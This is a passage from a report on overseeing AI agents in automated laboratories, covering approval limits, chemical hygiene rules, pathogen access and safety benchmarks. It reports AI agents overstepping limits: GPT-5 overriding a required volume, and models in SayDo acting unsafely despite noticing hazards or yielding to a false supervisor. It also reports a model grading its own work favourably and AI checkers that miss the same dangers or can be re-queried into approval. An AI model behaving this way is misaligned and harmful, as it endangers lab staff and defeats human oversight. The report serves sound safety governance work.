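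*Safe-SDL* places these checks in a "safety kernel", software separate from the AI model that plans the experiments. The kernel logs a request and the reasoning behind it, then reserves the equipment and reads the sensors. It simulates the whole operation, because a reaction may overheat before reaching a safe final temperature, and tests the simulation against the limits. It sends commands to the machines only after this test, then confirms that the result matches the plan. Safety engineers and compliance officers set the limits, while scientists are responsible for the purpose of the research. The framework does not specify a role for biosafety committees, but the list of limits is the natural thing for a committee to approve.

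A second mechanism, a control barrier function, corrects unsafe commands instead of refusing them as the kernel does. If a command would take the equipment out of its safe region, the controller replaces it with the closest command that keeps it inside. This works for a heater or a robot arm, which may need correcting faster than a person could react. It makes little sense for choosing genes, because no permitted gene is "closest" to a forbidden one, so the software should refuse a request for a forbidden gene and refer it to a person.

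There is little evidence that the framework works. In its main example, an agent orders the full amount of a catalyst added at once. The simulation predicts a rise to 300°C, the kernel blocks the order, and the agent plans a gradual addition over 30 minutes. The paper presents this as a documented case but gives no measurements, and leaves results from real deployments to a later version. The example also depends on predicting how a reaction heats up. Nobody can predict with similar confidence what a new combination of genes will do in a living organism, so in biology the software can check whether a request is on the committee's list but cannot replace the committee's assessment.

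Google researchers have tried a similar check on real equipment. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which every block of commands must pass a simulated run before the robot carries it out. When an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough, the simulator rejected the command because the tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long. The agent then switched to seven tips.

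All the tests used dye and water, but one showed how a sample could exceed a safety limit without the software recording it. The agent was meant to halve the concentration of several dyes eleven times. The pipette tips sat on the bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected, so for most of the dyes each step diluted the liquid only 1.4 to 1.5 times. The commands had passed the simulation. The agent noticed the discrepancy in the readings and suggested poor mixing, but a person had to watch the video to find the cause. Eleven correct steps would dilute a liquid 2,048 times, but at 1.45 per step the total is only about 60 times. If the liquid had been a toxin with a concentration limit, the last well could have held more than 30 times the concentration in the software's records. A committee should therefore ask which limits the laboratory checks by measurement and which it only calculates.

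*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that would make changes easier to detect. The agent writes each experiment as a structured file that sets out what to make and measure, without the detailed commands for each machine. Software checks the file before the run, then checks it against the state of the laboratory during the run. A reviewer could compare the file with the approved version and see what had changed. The Michigan team used the system in a battery laboratory, so its value for biological work is still uncertain.

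### The Toronto study

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto ran the most useful test of approved limits so far. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, they let an agent running on Claude Opus 5 choose measurements on a real instrument, within limits a researcher had approved.

The experiment used a known reaction that turns p-toluidine into a dye. The agent proposed a comparison of six oxidant systems, each at four strengths, with four control wells. Chemists reviewed the design, and people prepared all 28 wells by hand, so the agent did not run any reactions. After the reactions finished, the agent controlled the measurements, deciding which well to measure next, and interpreted the results. The instrument separated each sample into its components and identified them by mass.

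Before the campaign, the researcher saw a card with the objective, the permitted wells, the measurement method and the maximum number of injections, initially 20. An injection is one measurement of one sample. The researcher approved the card once and turned on a separate switch that let the agent act. The agent needed no further permission, but software checked every submission in several places, including on the instrument's own computer. The agent could not approve its own campaign or command the instrument directly.

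The agent made 465 tool calls, or requests to other software, in the main campaign. The checks refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason for refusal or delay | Requests | What the check prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Same request repeated | 3 | An endless loop of submissions |
| Well already in the queue | 3 | Spending the budget twice on one well |
| Campaign already exists | 2 | A second set of limits on the same experiment |
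| Another session using the instrument | 2 | Competing submissions |
| Researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 | An injection without permission |
| Instrument queue full | 1 | More than 20 runs in the queue |

All 12 came in the first 52 minutes. The agent later worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. It never submitted an unapproved method or exceeded its budget. It correctly identified potassium permanganate as the best oxidant, and three chemists agreed with its identification of the product.

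The total of 465 calls makes refusals look rarer than they were, because it includes calls that only read or analysed data. The agent's submissions led to 31 injections, and ten of the 12 refusals blocked or delayed other attempts to submit a well. Although the checks intervened regularly, Liu and colleagues call them "operational rather than chemical", since they did not assess whether an experiment was hazardous. A dangerous mixture in a permitted well would have passed all of them. The team suggests adding a separate chemical-safety agent to assess hazards before a person approves the limits.

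The study's most serious lapse came from the human researcher. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign record without going through the approval step. The software then enforced it as if it had been approved.

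The change did no harm, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But in a project with a pathogen, the same shortcut could break the NIH rules on changes. Researchers will often want to adjust limits soon after work begins, and if the software has no proper way to do this, they will work around it.

The limit also applied to only 20 of the instrument's 32 runs. It left out 11 injections made before the campaign was approved and one test with plain solvent. That was reasonable for measurements of a finished reaction, but if every run carried a risk of exposure, a committee would want the limit to include such runs too.

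The system had an emergency stop, but the team never tested it during the physical campaign. It would block new submissions but not interrupt an injection already under way. That matters little for a measurement lasting a few minutes, but it would matter more for an operation that could become dangerous while it ran.

In 23 simulated campaigns, the team gave the agent different injection budgets and returned the stored result for each well it chose. With eight or more injections, the agent always found the best well, usually on about the seventh. With 28, enough for every well, it worked through the plate in order and did not reach the best well until the 21st. Only one campaign used that budget, so this is tentative evidence that a generous limit can lead an agent to run more experiments than it needs. That possibility is a reason to keep limits tight when each experiment carries some risk.

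### Terms for an approval of limits

A committee that approves limits must write them precisely enough for software to enforce. The table lists the main terms, with invented figures for the yeast project.

| Term | What the approval should fix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Everything the agent may use; the software refuses anything else | One yeast strain and ten genes |
| Quantities | The most allowed in one vessel and in the whole laboratory | 50 millilitres and two litres |
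| Procedures | Permitted operations and the range of each setting | Growth at 20 to 37°C; no ultrasound |
| Equipment and place | Named machines, rooms and containment level | One robot in a BSL-1 laboratory |
| Runs | A daily and a total limit that include trials | 1,000 a day and 20,000 in all |
| Combinations and repetition | The total change allowed in one strain | Two added genes and 20 transfers |
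| Requests outside the limits | Who decides, while the experiment waits | One committee member, or the full committee for a third gene |
| Changes to the limits | Who may alter them, and how the software records it | A committee member, through the approval system |
| Expiry | An end date, and events that end the approval sooner | Six months, or a new AI model |

The approval should also set conditions for stopping the work and specify the records to keep. Its most important practical safeguard may be restricting who can edit the limits. Neither the agent nor the investigator should be able to change them alone, whether through the approval screen or directly in the database behind it.

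The committee should see the limits as the software stores them, because someone may have made a mistake translating them from the protocol. Before real work starts, the laboratory should run tests with water or dye in place of the organism. It should send the system some forbidden requests, show that the system refuses them, and test the emergency stop.

An early expiry date is sensible because the system's model, software or robots may change several times within the draft's three-year maximum. Fox and Martens recommend that automated laboratories define in advance which events require a procedure to be revalidated. A new model should be one of those events, even if the written limits stay the same, because it may request combinations that the old one never requested.

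A good record can justify some widening of an agent's limits. *Safe-SDL* suggests giving a system more autonomy after it has completed enough operations without an incident, typically hundreds. However, 300 runs without an incident would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an incident rate of almost 1%, or about ten incidents a day at 1,000 runs a day. The runs also provide little evidence about materials or procedures that the agent has not yet used, so a committee should assess those before allowing the agent to use them.

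## What a chemical hygiene officer must decide in advance

American chemistry laboratories control experiments through the employer's chemical hygiene plan, and usually nobody votes on a project before it starts. A company could therefore connect an agent to a synthesis robot and start it the same day, unless its plan required outside review. The company could also write new rules for agents at any time, without waiting for a federal agency.

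OSHA gives the chemical hygiene officer only an advisory role, so any power to stop an experiment has to come from the employer. The Standard's appendix, OSHA's *National Research Council Recommendations Concerning Chemical Hygiene in Laboratories (Non-Mandatory)*, describes a stronger role, in which the officer writes safety rules, inspects laboratories and approves purchases of high-risk chemicals. Control over purchases works well with an agent, which can't use a chemical that nobody has bought, but it doesn't stop the agent from making new combinations of chemicals already in stock.

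The appendix also recommends a risk assessment before any laboratory work. One approach it suggests is to ask what the hazards are, what the worst outcome would be, how to prevent it, how to protect people from it, and what to do if something goes wrong. The Standard does not require an assessment of each experiment. Britain's COSHH regulations go further by requiring employers to assess the risks before work that could expose staff to a hazardous substance, and to review the assessment when the work changes significantly.

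An officer can ask the same questions about everything an agent is free to do. The worst outcome is then the worst that could result from any request the equipment would accept.

### Parts of the plan that an agent strains

Standard operating procedures usually cover one chemical or one operation each, and rely on a trained chemist to notice when two of them conflict. An agent may combine a heating step from one with a reagent from another without recognizing the hazard. Pasting the procedures into its prompt is not enough, because it may not follow them. At Ginkgo, for example, GPT-5 overrode a required volume. The officer should separate instructions for people, such as what to check before opening the robot's enclosure, from limits on the agent, which software can enforce as *Safe-SDL* describes.

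Employers normally know which chemicals their staff will use when they choose fume hoods, gloves and other protection. If an agent picks the chemicals later, the protection has to suit the most dangerous chemical the agent could pick or make. An unattended robot also needs an airflow sensor that prevents a run from starting if the hood's fan has stopped, because there is no chemist at the bench who might notice.

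For particularly hazardous substances (certain carcinogens, reproductive toxins and highly poisonous chemicals), the employer must consider a designated area, containment devices, safe waste removal and decontamination. A designated area can be as small as one hood, so a robot's enclosure could qualify. But a mobile robot may carry residue out of the area. A shared waste bottle may also mix chemicals that no experiment combined.

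An agent may also make a particularly hazardous substance from ordinary ingredients. When a laboratory makes a substance of known composition for its own use, OSHA requires the employer to determine whether it is hazardous and, if so, to train staff. If a robot made 50 new compounds overnight, someone would have to make 50 such determinations. It would be simpler to treat every new product as particularly hazardous until a chemist decides otherwise.

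The plan's annual review may also be too infrequent for experiments run by an agent. GPT-5's six-month campaign could have started and finished between two reviews. The appendix recommends updating the plan whenever the laboratory introduces new processes, chemicals or equipment. That rule suits agents better, and it should also cover a change of AI model. The review should also check how well the approval rules have worked. If no request needed approval all year, or the approver agreed to every request that did, the thresholds may need to change.

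### Writing the prior-approval triggers

The prior approval provision is the most useful for controlling an AI agent. It requires the plan to set out "the circumstances under which a particular laboratory operation, procedure or activity" needs "prior approval from the employer or the employer's designee before implementation".

The word "circumstances" is broad enough to include the time of day or the absence of staff as well as the choice of chemical. The clause does not require a separate approval for each run, so an employer can approve a range of conditions more easily than a biosafety committee can under NIH's draft. OSHA does not define "designee", and an employer might try to have a second AI model give the approvals. The error rates of AI reviewers, discussed below, are a good reason to name a person.

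An officer might start with a list like this one, in which the thresholds are invented.

| Trigger | Example threshold | What the approver should see |
|---|---|---|
| New reagent class | Any chemical from a reactive group not yet approved | Its compatibility with everything in stock and in the waste bottle |
| Larger scale | More than twice the approved volume | Measured heat output and cooling capacity |
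| Higher temperature or pressure | More than 5°C above the approved temperature, or any increase in pressure | The vessel's rating, and the temperature at which the contents decompose |
| Unattended running | Heating or adding reagents when nobody can respond within 15 minutes | What the machine does if power, cooling or the network fails |
| Particularly hazardous substance | Any, as an ingredient or an expected product | Containment, waste and decontamination arrangements |
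| Several changes at once | Any two increases in scale, temperature or pressure, however small | An assessment of the combined effect |
| Surprising result | A temperature 5°C from the prediction, or unexplained gas | A chemist's explanation, before the next run |

The software should measure each change from the approved conditions. If it measured from the previous run, an agent could raise the temperature by 4°C ten times and never need permission. The plan should also treat an unanswered request as refused, so that an agent that asks at 3 a.m. has to wait until someone has read the request.

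The trigger for new reagent classes addresses a known weakness of AI models. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*, a review of AI in organic chemistry, warns that models often extrapolate poorly to unexplored chemistry, and that an agent's wrong decision could create hazardous conditions. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (Leong, Griesbach and colleagues, 2024) compares these laboratories with self-driving cars and other autonomous technologies. It argues that safeguards against accidents, from near misses to catastrophic failures, become essential as the range of chemical processes grows.

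The scale trigger protects a safety advantage that most self-driving laboratories now have, which is that they work with small quantities. Their main chemical risks are toxic emissions, fires and explosions, according to the review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, but they typically handle so little material that most incidents stay small.

### Sixty reagents

Suppose a robot has 60 reagents and the officer wants to check which ones are dangerous together. Each of the 60 can go with 59 others, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice:

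60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770 pairs

For combinations of three, the number is

60 × 59 × 58 ÷ 6 = 34,220 triples

At ten minutes each, the pairs would take 295 hours, or about 37 working days, and the triples would take nearly three years. An agent running 1,000 experiments a day could try every pair in less than two days. A 61st bottle would add 60 pairs and 1,770 triples. These figures don't account for different amounts, temperatures or orders of addition.

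Chemists reduce the number of combinations to check by sorting chemicals into reactive groups, such as acids or oxidisers, whose members tend to react in similar ways. If the 60 reagents fell into 12 groups, there would be only 78 pairs of groups to check, including each group with itself, which would take 13 hours. Software could then look up every request in the resulting table. Delley and colleagues describe building such compatibility tables into their simulator, although their tests used dye and water, so there were no dangerous combinations to detect.

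A table of pairs can miss a hazard that needs three ingredients, such as a catalyst that speeds up an otherwise slow reaction between two others. Information on individual chemicals also has gaps. CAMEO Chemicals is a US government database that assigns reactive groups, but its *Chemical Datasheet* for agaritine, a compound found in some mushrooms, has no ratings for the hazard diamond that firefighters use. Software should treat a blank as a reason to ask a chemist. Under the appendix, people should likewise assume that a substance of unknown toxicity is toxic.

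### Ten times the volume

According to the appendix, "reaction scale-ups pose special risks" and deserve additional review. The main reason is that a reaction produces heat throughout its volume but loses much of it through the vessel's walls, and volume grows faster than wall area. If a vessel keeps its shape while its volume grows tenfold, its height and width each grow by the cube root of ten, about 2.15, and its wall area grows by 2.15², about 4.64. Ten times the heat then has to leave through 4.64 times the wall area, so each unit of heat has less than half the cooling surface it had before.

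The effect on temperature can be much larger than 2.15, because most reactions speed up as they warm. Suppose a reaction in a small vessel settles at 5°C above its coolant, and its rate doubles with every 10°C. Let *D* be the temperature difference between the reaction and the coolant, and *s* the factor by which height and width have grown. The temperature is steady when the walls remove heat as fast as the reaction makes it:

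*D* = 5 × *s* × 2^((*D* − 5)/10)

In the small vessel, *s* is 1, and the equation balances when the temperature difference *D* is 5°C. In the larger vessel, *s* is 2.15, and no value of *D* balances it. When the difference is 10°C, the reaction produces heat as fast as the walls would remove it at a difference of 15°C. When the difference is 20°C, removing the heat would take a difference of 30°C. The reaction therefore keeps getting hotter until the reactants run out or something else changes, such as the solvent boiling.

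| Change | Temperature above the coolant |
|---|---|
| None | 5°C |
| Twice the volume | 7.5°C |
| Coolant 5°C warmer | 10°C |
| Twice the volume and coolant 5°C warmer | No steady temperature |
| Four times the volume | No steady temperature |
| Ten times the volume | No steady temperature |

This simple model leaves out evaporation and assumes equally good stirring in both vessels, so an officer couldn't use it to set a real limit. But it shows why small steps can mislead an agent. The first doubling of the volume adds only 2.5°C, and an agent that expected a similar rise from the second would be badly wrong. The model also shows why there is a trigger for several changes at once, because doubling the volume and warming the coolant by 5°C are each manageable alone but not together.

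The effect of scaling up depends heavily on the reaction. A reaction that settled at 2°C above its coolant in the small vessel would settle at about 5.5°C above it in a vessel ten times larger. The approver should therefore treat a larger run of the same reaction as a new hazard until someone has measured the heat it releases.

### What automated hazard review can do

Liu and colleagues suggest adding a chemical-safety agent to their system, El Agente Seguro, which Kang, Leong and colleagues presented in June 2026. The Toronto dye campaign ran without it, so that study can't show whether the agent would catch a dangerous plan.

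*ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI reviewers judge whether a synthesis is ready to run. For each of 34 published procedures, the researchers prepared three versions of the laboratory's records that differed in one record, and left the plan unchanged. One plan called for a fixed volume of a reagent solution. The reviewer should have approved the plan if the batch certificate gave the expected concentration, asked a person if the certificate omitted it, and rejected the plan if the concentration was so low that the fixed volume would deliver only 42% of the required amount. Chemists checked the correct answers for all 102 cases.

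The team compared three reviewers built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models: a single model, a committee of specialist agents for subjects such as toxicology and fire safety, and ChemTriage, which lists each requirement and links it to the record that meets it. ChemTriage first has a cheaper model review the plan. If that model finds that the plan fails an explicit requirement, no later step can reverse the finding. Otherwise, a stronger model reviews the plan from scratch.

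| | Single model | Committee of agents | ChemTriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved sound plans | 16% | 52% | 38% |
| Asked a person about missing facts | 85% | 14% | 85% |
| Rejected plans that conflicted with the records | 79% | 76% | 91% |
| Average cost per plan | $0.21 | $1.83 | $0.16 |
| Average time per plan | 2.7 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.2 minutes |

The committee cost the most and was the worst at noticing missing facts. ChemTriage did best overall, but it still approved 6 of the 66 plans it should have rejected or queried. One was a high-pressure experiment. The records showed that the laboratory had a pressure vessel but did not confirm the settings for the run.

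When Zhang and colleagues asked about one quantity at a time, the models read it with 94% to 98% accuracy. They had more trouble deciding which facts in a full set of records had to be settled before the run. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) tests a different skill, spotting hazards in a written scenario.

These scores measure readiness better than danger, since too little reagent will often only waste an experiment. The test may also have been easier than real work, because a simple program using only the wording of the changed record got the correct answer in 92 of the 102 cases.

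ChemTriage delayed 21 of 34 sound plans. At that rate, if an agent submitted 1,000 sound plans a day, a person would have to review about 620 of them, which would take 103 hours at ten minutes each. But ChemTriage never rejected a plan that was sound or merely lacked a fact. An officer could reasonably let such a reviewer reject plans that have crossed a trigger, before a person spends time on them, but shouldn't let it approve any.

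### When the checker shares the agent's mistakes

A model that checks another model may make the same mistakes. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 1,000 daily plans are dangerous and the checker misses one dangerous plan in 11, which is roughly ChemTriage's rate for plans it should have stopped or queried. About one dangerous plan a day gets through if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, but all ten could get through if the checker fails to recognize the same dangers as the agent.

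Zhang and colleagues found that the single model and ChemTriage made many of the same errors. Both were wrong on 19 cases, and they gave the same wrong answer on 18 of them. This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks that both would miss the same dangerous plans, because at least 15 of the 19 cases were sound plans that neither approved. Some overlap was also inevitable because ChemTriage uses the single model as its stronger reviewer.

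Using a checker from another company may help, but both models will have learned much of their chemistry from the same literature. Ralph Stuart, the chemical hygiene officer at Keene State College, has warned that this literature describes laboratory risks poorly. Stuart also points out in *Mining the Chemical Literature to Support Lab Risk Assessments* (2023) that laboratory work is often novel, which makes its risks hard to assess.

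Fixed rules avoid some of these problems. A rule against volumes above 50 millilitres produces the same result every time, however persuasive the agent's reasoning. AI reviewers are less consistent. In a follow-up test, ChemTriage changed its decision on 7 of 64 cases when the team ran each case three times. An agent that could resubmit a refused plan unchanged might eventually get it approved, so the software should block repeat requests.

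Fixed rules can also be wrong. In one case handled by the committee of agents, the agent that weighed the specialists' reports recommended rejection because the planned temperature, time and quantities conflicted with the published procedure. An ordinary program then turned the recommendation into an approval, because it discarded any objection that lacked a link to a recognised record and approved the plan by default when no objections remained. The team replayed the case with "approve", "escalate" and "reject" as the recommendation, and the program approved the plan every time.

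When the team changed the program to keep these objections, wrong approvals in a small test fell from three of six to one of six, while unnecessary holds rose from one of four to three of four. An officer should ask to see that the software refuses the run whenever a check fails, returns nothing or takes too long.

Independent sensors can catch errors that both the models and the rules miss. A temperature probe wired directly to the heater's power supply doesn't depend on anyone predicting the reaction correctly. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou et al., 2026) proposes using cameras to watch for fires, although its system interprets the images with another AI model.

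Sensors respond only once something has started to go wrong, and switching off the heater won't stop a reaction that makes its own heat. The probe that switches off the heater should therefore also stop the pumps that add reagent. Stopping the pumps may still be too late if the vessel already holds a lot of unreacted material, so the officer should limit how much can build up.

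## Training, competence and supervision when no person does the work

Software limits and sensors can do part of a trained person's work at the bench, but the safety rules still rely on that person for much of the rest. Under NIH's draft policy, the committee assesses the "training, and expertise of personnel" before it approves a project. The principal investigator must then supervise laboratory staff, correct their errors, and make sure they understand the policy and have adequate biosafety training. The duty to supervise predates the draft, and the University of South Carolina's *principal investigator responsibilities* reproduces it from the current Guidelines.

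The draft does not define "personnel". At Ginkgo, a committee could have assessed the eight people who loaded the machines, but the draft includes no method for assessing the model that chose the mixtures.

### Personnel, equipment or procedure

Treating an agent as personnel would at least make the committee ask whether it is competent, but the label fits badly in most other ways. An investigator can retrain a technician who makes a mistake and expect the lesson to last, whereas an agent may start its next session with no memory of the correction. The investigator would have to change the agent's standing instructions or, better, the limits in the software. Listing the agent as the worker could also leave nobody responsible for cleaning up a spill.

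Treating an AI agent as equipment keeps every duty with a person. But the investigator's maintenance duty covers only facilities, containment equipment and protective equipment. It might cover an agent that controls the ventilation of a BSL-3 laboratory, but probably not one that chooses DNA sequences. Equipment rules also focus on malfunctions. The draft incident template from NIH (2026) lists "equipment/mechanical failure" as a kind of incident, but when GPT-5 overfilled the wells on one of Ginkgo's plates, the machines carried out the design correctly.

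If the agent counts as a procedure, the committee reviews it with the rest of the protocol. The committee can read a written procedure to learn what will happen, but an agent writes new procedures after the review is finished.

Whether an agent is classed as personnel, equipment or a procedure matters most when a developer replaces its model overnight. If the agent is personnel, the new model is a new worker whose competence no one has assessed. If it is equipment, the update looks like routine maintenance, which a laboratory would not normally report to its committee. Classing it as a procedure is safest for updates, because an update is then a change to approved research, which the committee or its delegate must review beforehand if it could affect the risk assessment.

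A committee can combine three ways of treating an agent without waiting for NIH. It can treat the agent as equipment when it assigns duties, so that every duty goes to a person, and as a procedure when something changes. It can also test the agent's competence, as it would ask about a new technician's. The application would name the model, its version and a person for each task that staff would otherwise have done, such as reading the plan, answering alarms and decontaminating the robot. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach for scientific reasons. It assesses the whole connected system, including people's decisions and actions, so that a label such as "autonomous" does not hide who is responsible for recovery when a run fails.

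The people who still work in the laboratory may need more training than before. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues note that self-driving laboratories often employ engineers and computer scientists who lack a chemist's background in safety. A software engineer who restarts a jammed robot at night is doing laboratory work, so the committee should ask about that person's training too.

### Who has access to a listed pathogen?

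The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with a federal list of pathogens and toxins called "select agents", is a harder case because it approves named people. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) describes how the program works. Institutions and individuals must register for the specific pathogens they want to use. The FBI runs background checks, and federal inspectors visit before work begins, at renewal every three years, and often without notice in between. By 2016, when about 300 institutions were registered, the program had suspended or revoked permission to use listed pathogens at about ten.

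The FBI cannot run a background check on a language model, so an agent cannot be one of the cleared individuals. If an agent directs a robot that handles a listed pathogen, the institution has to decide which people are using the pathogen. One obvious candidate is the scientist who started the campaign. Someone who can rewrite the agent's instructions, perhaps from another country, could also move the pathogen around the laboratory, and so could an engineer at the AI developer who can alter the model.

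A cautious institution would treat control of the robot as access to the pathogen. Only cleared people would have accounts on the system, the model would run on computers that outsiders cannot change, and a cleared person would approve each order that involves the pathogen. These controls would remove much of the speed that makes agents attractive, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for work with anthrax.

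The program also requires special approval for some experiments, including ones that make a listed pathogen resistant to drugs. By late 2021 it had prevented about ten experiments in this restricted category. An AI agent could propose a restricted experiment for an ordinary reason, because biologists routinely add resistance genes to bacteria to pick out the cells they have modified. The software should therefore block such requests whatever reason the agent gives.

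Clearance is also limited because the list covers only pathogens already known to be dangerous, and agents make this limit more important. Anderson-Samways and Acharya criticise the program for missing newly engineered pathogens. Canada also requires a licence and a risk assessment for potentially dangerous work with newly engineered pathogens. In the United States, an agent that designed a dangerous organism not on the list would not trigger the program's checks on people.

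### Knowing the rule, spotting the hazard, acting safely

Mixing bleach with acid releases toxic chlorine gas. To avoid this, an agent has to know that the two react, recognise that the waste beaker in front of the robot contains acid, and decline to pour bleach into it when a busy colleague asks it to clear the bench. A model can manage the first and fail at the others, so a test of one ability is weak evidence about the others.

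LabSafety Bench mainly tests knowledge. It has 765 multiple-choice questions aligned with OSHA's rules, and written scenarios in which a model must identify hazards and predict the consequences of unsafe actions. In the original evaluation, no model scored above 70% at identifying the hazards. Those models are now several generations old, but better results on written questions would still not show how a model behaves with a robot.

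*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a robot's view of the laboratory. The team recorded 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, using cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes, then listed what was unsafe, explained the hazard and wrote a plan of action. The correct plan was to stop and alert a person if the hazard was moderate, and to refuse if it was severe. The researchers based the safety criteria on OSHA's Laboratory Standard and gave trained people the same test.

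| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 92.0% | 76.4% | 77.1% | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Overall safety score, out of 100 | 87.3 | 53.7 | 52.6 | 51.2 | 41.7 |
| Plans that matched the experts' plans | 85.4% | 50.0% | 42.1% | 41.5% | 32.9% |
| High-risk scenes judged too mild | 5.5% | 32.9% | 22.9% | 26.5% | 28.6% |

Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o tied on the multiple-choice questions, but their safety scores differed by almost ten points. A committee that gave both models the quiz it gives new staff would have found no difference between them. The models also paid too little attention to glassware and other transparent containers, which is a serious weakness in a laboratory.

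The safety scores probably overstate the gap between models and people. Part of the score depends on how closely a model's list of hazards overlaps with reference answers written by human annotators, so a model lost marks for raising a sensible concern that the annotators had left out. The test also shows why an AI model should not mark its own work. GPT-4o graded the plans and gave its own plans an average of 78.4 out of 100, although only a third of them matched the experts'.

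The models in LABSHIELD date from March 2026 or earlier, and they wrote plans without carrying them out. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested newer models in November and let them act. It has eleven tasks, six in a laboratory and five in a kitchen, and four of the laboratory tasks come from LabSafety Bench scenarios. Every instruction is harmless in itself, and the danger comes from the scene. In one task, a colleague asks the robot to put anything that needs to stay cold into the fridge, but one item is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is for reagents.

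Each model faced the same task in six forms, ranging from a chat question about what an imagined robot should do to controlling a simulated robot arm, one command at a time, using camera images. If the model declined, a scripted colleague pressed it up to three times, first with reassurance, then by claiming to be the bench supervisor, and finally by complaining about the delay. The six models made 11,480 attempts in total, including attempts at harmless versions of each task.

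Across all models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. For the laboratory tasks alone, it rose from 14% to 42%. Three models with downloadable weights account for the increase: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% in every form. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31% with no clear trend.

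DeepSeek's model was about as safe as OpenAI's in chat, but it acted unsafely four times in five when it controlled a robotic arm. A committee that relied on a chat test would have approved it.

Few of these failures happened because the model didn't know about the hazard. In 73% of unsafe attempts, the model flagged the hazard before going ahead. Ignorance also doesn't explain why the models handled the same hazard, mixing bleach and acid, less safely in one task than in another. They did something unsafe in 3 of 60 attempts when the simulated robot had to empty leftovers into a waste beaker, but in 19 of 60 when it had to make up a buffer from two stock bottles.

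The models also gave in to pressure about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. This is a problem for any system that relies on human supervision, because the person pressing the model claimed to be the supervisor. If an agent objects to a step, someone other than the person who requested it should decide whether to proceed.

SayDo has only eleven tasks, which is a small sample of what can go wrong, and the ten attempts at each task differed only through chance in the model's output. All the models ran at a low reasoning setting. Declining was the only safe response to the hazardous version of each task, which favours cautious models, and the safest models sometimes refused harmless tasks too. The test also left out the checks a laboratory would have between the agent and the robot. The figures are therefore evidence about the agent's own conduct, not an estimate of how often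 accidents would happen.

Such checks can make up for some of what an agent lacks, if someone translates the written rules into software correctly. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to do this translation. Given a rule against mixing a substance with bleach, the model lists the chemicals, the robot actions to watch and the condition to test, and the software blocks any pour that breaks the rule. In a simulated laboratory, the rate of unsafe events fell from 39.5% when an untrained version translated the rules to 23.8% with the full system. On rules from sources it had not seen in training, the system reproduced the experts' exact condition only 23% of the time, so a chemical hygiene officer should read each translated rule before relying on it.

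### Testing again after an update

An approval based on any of these tests applies only to the model tested, because a replacement may be better at one task and worse at another. In *LABSHIELD*, Gemini 3 Pro judged 77.1% of high-risk scenes correctly, compared with 66.7% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, but only 42.1% of its plans matched the experts', compared with 49.4% for Flash.

An agent's settings can affect its safety as much as the choice of model. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on synthetic chemistry, including whether they would help to make controlled and designer drugs. Their safety behaviour varied with the reasoning setting and the notation used for the molecule. Someone who lowers the reasoning setting to save money may therefore change how the agent treats a hazardous request, even though the model's name and version stay the same.

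A laboratory should rerun its safety tests whenever the model, its settings, its instructions or its tools change, and the agent should not choose experiments until it passes. The tests need to include hazardous situations in which the agent receives ordinary instructions, harmless versions of the same situations, and a colleague who argues with the agent. They should use the laboratory's own robot and software, with dye or water in place of dangerous substances.

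One run of each scene is too few, because models vary from run to run. Suppose an update makes the agent put a culture in the wrong fridge one time in ten. The probability that ten test runs all go well is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so the laboratory would miss the problem about a third of the time. With 30 runs the probability falls to about 4%. More runs of the fridge scene would say nothing about spills, so the laboratory needs many different scenes as well.

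How often this work must be repeated depends partly on the kind of model. A laboratory that downloads an open-weight model can keep the same file for years. A company that hosts its model online may update or withdraw it, so the laboratory needs a contract that guarantees a fixed version or at least requires notice of changes. However, the three open-weight models in SayDo were much less safe with a robot than the hosted models, so on this evidence an institution should not choose an open-weight model for its stability alone.

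### What it means to supervise an agent

Supervision in an automated laboratory can mean that a person approves each step in advance, watches the work with the power to stop it, or reviews it afterwards. Approving each step gives the most control but soon becomes impossible when an agent runs hundreds of experiments a day. Reviewing the work afterwards takes the least time, but it comes too late to prevent anything irreversible. In its draft, NIH tells investigators to supervise staff and correct their errors but does not specify which kind of supervision to use.

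The disagreement became public when *Nature* published AutoDNA in November 2026. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes it as a laboratory, built by scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment. The agents plan the work and coordinate the instruments. In demonstrations, they improved a method of making DNA, stored a digital message in DNA and read it back by sequencing. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, restocked it, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results.

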